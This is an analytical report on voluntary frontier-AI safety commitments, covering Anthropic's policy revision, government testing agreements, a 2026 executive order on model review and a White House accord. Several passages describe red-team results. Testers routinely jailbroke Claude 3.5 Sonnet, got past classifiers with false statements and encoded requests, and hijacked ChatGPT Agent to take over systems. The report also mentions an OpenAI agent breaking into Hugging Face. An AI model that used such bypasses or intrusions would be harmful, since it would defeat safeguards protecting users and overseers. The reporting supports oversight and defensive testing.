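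Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, it had found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

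Williams and Freund add that the old policy rewarded self-deception. If a company must spend heavily, or even stop, once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason not to declare it.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It added a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover public models and internal models that pose significant extra risks. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, an independent reviewer must see the full version.

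Anthropic also still promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained the risk but Anthropic has not. Neither condition applies when a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic expects a pause to do the most harm in that situation, which is also when stopping would hurt the company most.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer put any value on AI developers' safety promises. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, had already addressed this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that it was easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves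 to the mast". One reader replied to Karnofsky on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and to hold the company to it.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but his critics have the better case about the promise, because a company that gains trust from a strong reading of its words, and lets its staff repeat that reading, owes something to the people who believed it. Williams and Freund are more forgiving of the change itself. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that rivals will weaken their own policies without adding similar reports, and that Anthropic will mostly be evaluating itself. They add that if only collective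 action can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, took the change as a sign that Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods of assessing risk were falling behind the models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

It is unclear whether the new policy is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Paragraph IV still commits companies not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds the thresholds, with no exception for when competitors are less careful. But the clause that lets companies' approaches evolve covers all eight paragraphs, and Anthropic met the clause's only condition by publishing its reasons at length. A government that objected would have to argue that the clause does not let companies change their promise to stop.

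Anthropic had the best claim of any developer to have adopted its policy out of conviction, yet its account of what it kept and what it dropped closely fits the cost explanation. It says it put its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons into effect in May 2025 "at reasonable costs". It dropped the commitments it expected to be ruinous or impossible. Anthropic also named the fading prospect of federal rules among its reasons, which gives the regulatory explanation some support. The expert explanation fits less well, but it retains some support because Anthropic justified the change with a safety argument that some specialists accept.

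### What the frameworks changed

Companies found it much easier to publish a framework than to be bound by one. Twelve companies published frameworks, six of which covered both kinds of halt, and the company with the highest-scoring framework then withdrew its unconditional version. Companies can also revise their frameworks easily. METR now lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, so the company has changed it four more times since February 2026. Anthropic publishes its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders struggle to tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or a weaker commitment.

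The frameworks nonetheless affected how some companies built their products. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content, to comply with its own policy. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. The evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim, but the filters are real changes to the products and can annoy legitimate users.

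Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders see when a company exceeds or weakens it. If xAI had not published its draft, researchers could not have shown that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits. Critics could likewise quote Anthropic's old wording against its new policy. The White House commitments contained no thresholds, so outsiders had much less to hold companies to.

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the frameworks when they wrote rules for frontier developers. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer, because a company cannot easily violate a promise about what it "may consider".

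## Testing agreements with the US institute, 2024 to 2026

On 29 August 2024, 100 days after the Seoul summit, the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements went deeper than the White House commitments, because officials could now examine the models themselves.

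NIST published a summary of the memoranda but not the memoranda themselves. The summary does not specify how many days of access the institute gets, which models count as "major" or who may see the results. A memorandum of understanding usually has no legal force, and the institute cannot delay or block a launch, so a company that stopped cooperating would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

It is unclear when the negotiations began, but they cannot have taken more than about ten months, since President Biden signed the executive order that led to the institute on 30 October 2023. OpenAI had publicly offered early access by 1 August 2024, four weeks before the memorandum (Dataconomy, 2024). Both companies were already doing something similar in Britain, so the memoranda added a second tester to an existing practice. OpenAI had reached a comparable deal with the UK institute in June, and Anthropic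 released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month after a British test.

OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. It had disbanded its unit for controlling "superintelligent" AI, and prominent staff had resigned. Dataconomy described the offer of early access as a response to the criticism that followed. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, argued that a government stamp of approval would help OpenAI win trust, and that the company would not want rivals to get one first. The institute does not give stamps of approval, though customers might not know this.

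Anthropic's public position had also changed. Jack Clark had complained about the difficulty of pre-deployment testing, but four months later he told FedScoop that the new collaboration "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks". A California bill on frontier models was pending that month, so the companies also had a reason to show that voluntary testing worked.

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

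The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. According to their technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a "development set" of tasks and checked the results for faults that might make the model seem less capable than it was. They adjusted their prompts and software, then ran the full set. Some faults remained because the early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so staff returned to the development set, fixed more of the faults and ran everything again. They gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released the model on 5 December.

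The report describes the time allowed only as "a limited period". Running the full set twice must have used much of it.

The tests covered cyberattack skills, biology, and software and AI development. Unlike the Sonnet test, they did not cover safeguards. OpenAI had not yet added all the protections planned for the public version, so a safeguard test would have revealed little about the final product.

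The US institute tested cyberattack skills with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers collected from public hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by exploiting a weakness in a system. The model writes a command, the testers' software runs it in an isolated environment and returns the result, and the model writes its next command. An attempt fails if the model hasn't submitted the flag after 100 messages.

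Each model tried every challenge ten times. o1 solved 45% of the challenges (18 of 40) at least once, compared with 35% (14 of 40) for the best comparison model. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%, against 30%. o1 therefore succeeded in about 78% of its attempts at the challenges it could solve at all (35 divided by 45), so extra attempts helped it only a little.

With only 40 challenges, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so o1's 10-point lead may partly reflect which challenges were chosen. The UK institute found no such lead on its own 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. o1 solved 79% of the challenges at the "technical non-expert" level, while the best comparison model solved 90%. At the harder "cybersecurity apprentice" level, both models solved 46%.

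Most of the limitations the institutes acknowledged would make their scores too low. A version of o1 that was better at using tools might have done better. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and an attacker could spend more. With more time, the institutes could have tried more ways of setting up the model as an agent.

The Sonnet test was more awkward for the developer, Anthropic, because NIST reported that the UK institute could "routinely" get past the model's safeguards, using both public and privately developed jailbreaks. Anthropic released the model anyway, which was not necessarily reckless, since other developers' models had the same weakness. The technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also found that the model mostly scored well below human experts in biology, although it beat them on questions about DNA and protein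 sequences when it had software tools. The UK institute did not publish its own biology results.

### Weaknesses found and fixed in 2025

In 2025 the institutes moved from testing single models before launch to looking for security flaws over several months. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. Early access helped the institute's staff understand the system, and they attacked the released version in July.

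The testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then found a way round those protections by combining ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

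Anthropic gave the US and UK institutes several versions of its classifiers, including some not yet deployed with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could bypass early versions by putting false statements in a prompt or encoding harmful requests. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of encoded requests. In response to a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request, the company redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

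The testers had far more access than ordinary users. Anthropic gave them versions of its models with no safeguards, partial safeguards and full safeguards, along with internal documents and the classifiers' scores in real time. During critical periods, the testers and the company were in contact every day.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose, but fixing a flaw within a day or redesigning a safeguard is a more tangible result than publishing a report. Some of the best results also came from work after release. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can be more valuable than one-off tests before a launch, and the memoranda had provided for access both before and after release.

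### The change of administration

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept voluntary agreements and testing among the institute's duties. It also told the institute to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems. The arrangement might easily have ended that year, because President Trump's administration disliked much of what it associated with AI safety, and Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" when he renamed the institute.

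The institute and the companies later renegotiated the 2024 memoranda to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios in May 2026 that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither the old terms nor the new ones are public, but the official announcements show how the emphasis changed.

| | Memoranda of August 2024 | New remit of June 2025 | Agreements of May 2026 |
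|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Safe and trustworthy AI innovation | Secure AI and stronger American innovation | Security of frontier AI and knowledge of what it can do |
| Risks | A range of risk areas | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and rivals' AI | National-security risks |
| Setting | Not specified | Unclassified | Classified testing allowed |
| Role of the UK institute | Works closely on feedback to companies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

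The two institutes kept working together, although the later announcements did not mention Britain. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the UK institute as a partner in the security work. It describes that work as protection for American companies, whereas the 2024 announcement described testing as a way to make AI safer. The testers seem to have continued much the same work under a new justification.

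On 5 May 2026, 20 months after the first memoranda, the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All three had attended the Bletchley Park summit and supported testing there. NIST reported that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, an average of about two a month since August 2024. The total includes assessments made after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests is lower. NIST did not list the models.

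The 2026 agreements also cover research and information sharing. Evaluators from across the government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that the institute convenes.

The institute lost two directors within a few months that year. Officials reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Testing several models a year under each of five agreements is a lot of work for an office with that budget.

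### Developers without an agreement

NIST's two announcements name five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta to join them. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing The New York Times, called Meta the only holdout among major American developers. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026). Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to meet the president's advisers on 4 August to discuss voluntary testing, according to *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (Reuters, 2026). It is unclear whether Meta has since signed an agreement with the institute.

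Whether Meta is the only holdout depends on which companies count as major developers. Amazon and Nvidia both published safety frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments, but neither is among the five developers with testing agreements. No foreign developer is among them either, though the institute has evaluated models from China's DeepSeek, which it could do without an agreement because the models' weights are open.

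Meta is the most informative case. It had already agreed to the White House, Bletchley and Seoul texts, so its delay in signing a testing agreement did not reflect a general unwillingness to make promises. Meta could decide for itself how to comply with a public commitment, while a testing agreement would let government staff examine its unreleased models. If Meta considered that access burdensome, its delay is consistent with the explanation that developers quickly accept agreements that place little burden on them. However, the institute may have asked Meta later than it asked the others.

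### What companies gain and risk

Security help is the best-documented gain. In the earlier inequality, free expertise lowers C, the added cost, and can even make it negative.

Suppose a company spends $1 million of staff time supporting a test whose findings it would have paid $2 million for. The added cost is minus $1 million, so the company should sign even if nobody else hears about the agreement. If the test also delays a launch by a week, at a cost of $10 million, the added cost becomes $9 million. A developer that can set the length of the test, or launch before it ends, avoids most of the cost of delay while keeping most of the value of the findings.

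A company cannot hire people to tell it which answers about nuclear weapons would help someone build one, because much of the relevant information is classified. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The company now uses the classifier on Claude's traffic and planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. This work was separate from the institute's agreements, but it shows what a developer can learn from security agencies.

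Testing may also help a company sell to the government. The Commerce Department told the institute to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, all potential customers for AI. An official who has watched experts test a model may find it easier to approve its purchase. This benefit is harder to document than the security fixes.

A strong federal institute could also spare companies from dealing with many regulators and different rules in different states. OpenAI wants the US institute to lead testing of the most advanced systems within a single national regime, arguing that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access. It has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money. These proposals would suit OpenAI, and they may well also be good policy.

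A company that agrees to testing also risks delay, leaks and adverse findings. Classified testing can make leaks less likely. But if the findings are also classified, company engineers without security clearance may not learn everything they need to fix a flaw.

A bad test result can embarrass a developer even when the institute cannot stop a launch, as with the published results on Sonnet's safeguards. The US institute has since stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Without these reports, testing is less risky for companies, but it also does less for their reputations because customers cannot see how a model did.

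### How well national security explains the agreements

The national-security explanation is stronger here than it was for the public commitments of 2023. Security agencies were involved early. During the o1 test in late 2024, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the model might perform in real operations. President Biden was still in office, so the security interest began before the institute was renamed.

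The government's interest in knowing what American and Chinese models can do also explains why the arrangement survived. An administration that wanted less regulation kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, added work on rivals' AI and later allowed classified testing. Expert agreement and companies' reputations would have given Lutnick little reason to do this.

The timing in 2026 suggests the same explanation. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that concern about security surged after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April. The three new agreements came 28 days after that announcement. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* also linked the expansion to models' growing ability to find and exploit software flaws, and to competition with China.

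News that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models came only a day before the agreements. Lawyers can hardly have negotiated three agreements in a day, so the news itself did not cause them. But the companies may have heard about the idea privately some weeks earlier, so the regulatory explanation remains possible for May 2026. The same alarm about hacking could also have produced both the proposal and the agreements.

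The national-security explanation is weaker for 2024. The first memoranda referred to a range of risks, and both companies had already accepted testing in Britain, where the American government was not the one asking. Low added cost and concern for reputation explain those signatures fairly well. The institute's small budget also weakens the national-security explanation, because a government that considered these tests vital to its security could have spent far more than $10 million a year on them. It may, though, have preferred to rely on the larger security agencies, whose spending on AI tests is not public.

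Officials' interest in testing does not explain why companies agreed to it. The free security work may have been enough to persuade Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta is better evidence of pressure, since it did not say it hoped to sign an agreement until the administration had pushed it to submit its models.

### Reporting to the White House

The institute is formally part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has gained influence over it. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House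 official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The institute still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was acting as its director.

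Critics worry that political officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think a closer link to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. Both could happen. A bigger budget would let the institute test more models, but its results would be less useful if readers suspected that officials had edited them.

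The Associated Press described a fear that findings could be altered, but no known case of this. The concern is still reasonable, because Cairncross's office reportedly made September's request to keep new models from the UK institute. He therefore has an interest in who sees test results as well as in what they contain. The White House also wants American developers to stay ahead of foreign ones, and a bad result for an American developer could conflict with that aim.

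Publishing test results would be the simplest protection. The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes vehicles, shares the data and sets standards. Some findings about AI, such as a working method of attack, are too dangerous to publish, but the institutes published long reports on Sonnet and o1 without revealing such a method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have evidence it can verify, rather than having to rely entirely on faith in institutions. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its own expertise immediately.

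### Models that companies keep to themselves

The 2024 memoranda tied access to a model's public release. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Some of the dangers exist even without a release. Thieves could steal the weights, and a model with access to the company's computers could damage those systems or interfere with research. A model that is good at AI development could also help to build its successor before any outsider has examined either model. The institutes tested o1 for this skill, but only shortly before its launch.

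The agreements cover some unreleased models. Anthropic says it has given the institutes access at various stages of development, and NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations includes evaluations of models that "remain unreleased". That phrase could describe a model a week from launch or one that a company meant to keep for its own staff, and it leaves unclear whether the tests took place before employees started using the model.

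A test before internal use would need a trigger other than the launch date, such as the end of training or the first time employees give a model access to important systems. Outsiders can see when a model launches but not when either of these events happens, so the institute would have to rely on the company to tell it when a test was due.

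## The June 2026 executive order on voluntary model review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created another route, alongside the agreements with the US institute, for government testing of models that are unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the system.

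The agencies had to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners' early access is meant partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

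The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait well over a month after the government first sees a model. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the terms.

The signed order also postpones the question of what happens if a model does badly. Mitchell (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *SCOOP* on 20 May that the draft would do the same.

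Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that because the threshold is classified, officials have some discretion to widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

### How the May draft stalled

News that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models broke on 4 May. Four days later, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that a draft order would not require government approval. If officials ever seriously intended to require approval, they had apparently dropped it from this order almost two weeks before the widely reported lobbying.

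The White House showed companies a draft late on 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), which relies on Politico. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, according to Fortune (2026). He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Politico also reported these arguments, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold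 Feet*.

Most of what is known about these conversations comes from unnamed sources. On the record, Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay, PYMNTS reported. Attendance at the ceremony was also a problem, since Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had reportedly said they could not come. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the calls may have changed his mind less than the headlines implied.

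Trump faced pressure from the other side too. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to urge him to sign.

The industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to one person who spoke to Semafor. It had been giving the US institute access to its models since 2024, so another government review would have added less work for OpenAI than for Meta, which had no testing agreement. This difference is as expected if developers accept reviews more readily when they add little work. xAI fits this explanation less well, because it had signed an agreement with the institute two weeks before Musk's reported call.

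### What changed in the text

Gizmodo published the leaked draft in full. The signed order matches it almost word for word, which is good evidence that the leak was genuine.

| Provision | Draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Through the director of NIST | Through the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST |
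| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Unchanged |
| Who designates them | The director of the NSA | Unchanged |
| Participation | Voluntary | Unchanged |
| Licensing | No authority for mandatory licences, preclearance or permits | Unchanged |

The remaining differences are small edits, such as replacing "U.S. Government" with "Federal Government". The lobbying firm BGR (2026) singled out the same two changes. Of the two, only the shorter window matters much to developers.

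Some press coverage made the retreat look larger than it was. The Washington Times (2026) presented the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement as new in the signed version, but the draft contained the same clause. SiliconANGLE wrote that the draft called for models "at least" 90 days before release, but 90 days was the maximum.

Companies did not get everything they wanted. Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day window, according to BGR. The window fell from 90 days to 30, which was 79% of the reduction they sought. The government still defines which models count and has a say in choosing the trusted partners. The Treasury kept its leading role, although an industry source had questioned its expertise in testing models for security flaws. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the industry and said Sacks had won a delay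 but "lost the war".

The window was nonetheless probably the most expensive part of the draft. If each week of delay costs a developer $10 million, as in the earlier invented example, 14 days would cost $20 million, 30 days about $43 million and 90 days about $129 million. A developer could avoid much of this cost by running the review alongside its own final tests, but that is far easier with a one-month window than with a three-month one.

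The licensing clause protected developers less than it seems to. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a new law or an existing statutory power. The order does not invoke such a power, so the clause ruled out something the order could not have created anyway. The clause also covers only "this section" of the order and leaves officials free to use other powers, such as export controls.

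### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Anthropic welcomed the order on the day Trump signed it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). OpenAI had reportedly supported the longer window, so it had accepted the order before Trump signed it. But neither company had a framework to agree to yet, because the order only told agencies to design one with developers.

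Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. An official said it was complete by the 1 August deadline and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way. On 4 August officials took companies through the finished text, 63 days after Trump signed the order and 77 days after companies first saw a draft of the order.

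Everything known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. On the day of the August meeting, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies would review the models, which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Employees' access would be limited, though it is unclear whether this means the government's employees or the developer's. A limit on government staff would protect developers' secrets, but if developers had to keep their own staff away from a new model for a month, they would lose a good deal of research time.

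Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit model versions close to the ones they planned to release. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

Open-weight models are exempt, though officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the review to them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a review before release would be especially useful. The exemption makes more sense as a way to keep the programme acceptable to industry.

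Industry had more influence over the framework than over the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies had sent back edits to a draft. They were not allowed to scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, so they have been working largely from memory. Sources said it was still unclear how to contact the government about a model, who would review it and which models counted; one said the official definition amounted to "you know what I mean".

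The final text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release. By then an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is not known whether an earlier draft included such a process, so this may be an omission rather than a concession.

Companies that were not at the meeting know even less. Semafor reported that people in the industry feared these companies might not opt in to a review they knew so little about. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

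Critics on both the left and the right complained about the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune). The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified.

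The government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found nearly everything of interest redacted (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Although the two sides reached an agreement in September, the Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

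Joining a programme whose members and terms are secret is unlikely to earn a company much public trust. It is more likely to improve the company's standing with officials. Morrison Foerster advised in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that early participation could build credibility with national-security agencies and give a developer more influence over the choice of trusted partners.

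### Whether voluntary review works as a licence

The government's handling of three models in June and July, before the framework was finished, made many observers doubt that the review was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Mythos and Fable. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

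Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that these events add up to a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the president now effectively decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks no single step created a licence, but that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every developer that came afterwards. He pursued the argument in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Lawfare, October 2026), asking which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments.

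Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. But he objects that Congress has not authorised this system and that developers have no published rules and no clear route to a court. He warns that officials could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election.

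People with quite different politics reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to win approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the delay to GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy reached beyond Anthropic.

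Others read the order as a light measure. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed that the order does not compel companies to share anything and lets the White House put off harder decisions. Arnold & Porter (2026) took a middle position. The firm saw the shorter window as a concession but thought the core of the plan, including classified review, had survived.

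The light reading is right about the order's text, and probably also about practice for developers of open-weight models or less advanced systems. For the leading developers of closed models, Conner's account fits the summer of 2026 better. OpenAI had a finished product and wanted to release it to everyone, but waited until officials agreed. In September, an official also described it as policy that US authorities test every new frontier model before the UK institute does.

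Conner's case still has two gaps. He infers that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI had reportedly backed the review in May, before any export controls, and might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The controls also applied to models already on the market, and there is no evidence that officials imposed them because Anthropic had refused a review. The clearest test of whether the system is voluntary would be how officials responded if a leading developer released a covered model without review. No such release is publicly known, and outsiders might not recognise one because the threshold and the list of participants are both secret.

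The order supports the cost explanation on one reading and counts against it on the other. If it was a light measure, companies accepted something that placed little burden on them. Five developers already had testing agreements with the US institute, and the one substantial change between draft and signature cut the most burdensome demand by two thirds. The support is imperfect, since companies would have preferred 14 days and other unpopular provisions remained.

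If the review works as a licence, we can infer little about its cost from companies' acceptance. Suppose a review costs a developer $43 million and joining brings in only $9 million. The developer would lose $34 million by joining, so it would normally refuse. But if refusing carried a 5% chance that officials would shut off a model worth $1 billion, refusal would cost $50 million on average, and the developer would join at once, just as it would if the review cost nothing.

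The order of events suggests that both readings are partly right. OpenAI's reported support and Anthropic's welcome came before the export controls, so a low added burden or a wish to please officials can explain them. By the time officials showed companies the finished framework in August, the government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market and held back one of OpenAI's. Refusing had become risky, so for any company that joined after that, national-security demand explains the decision at least as well as the low burden does.

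## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, eight weeks after officials showed companies the finished review framework, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for artificial intelligence in general.) The accord concerns how companies check themselves, whereas the testing agreements and the June order let government staff examine models. It fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Unlike the framework, it is public, because Trump posted it online the day it was signed.

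### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
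2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have long managed risk in a similar way. Each layer should catch problems that the previous one missed or withheld. Suppose a company's engineers run a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens. The internal team tries to get past the filter, and then the outside auditor tries with its own methods. If both get past it and the filter is still unchanged three months later, the board committee should ask why.

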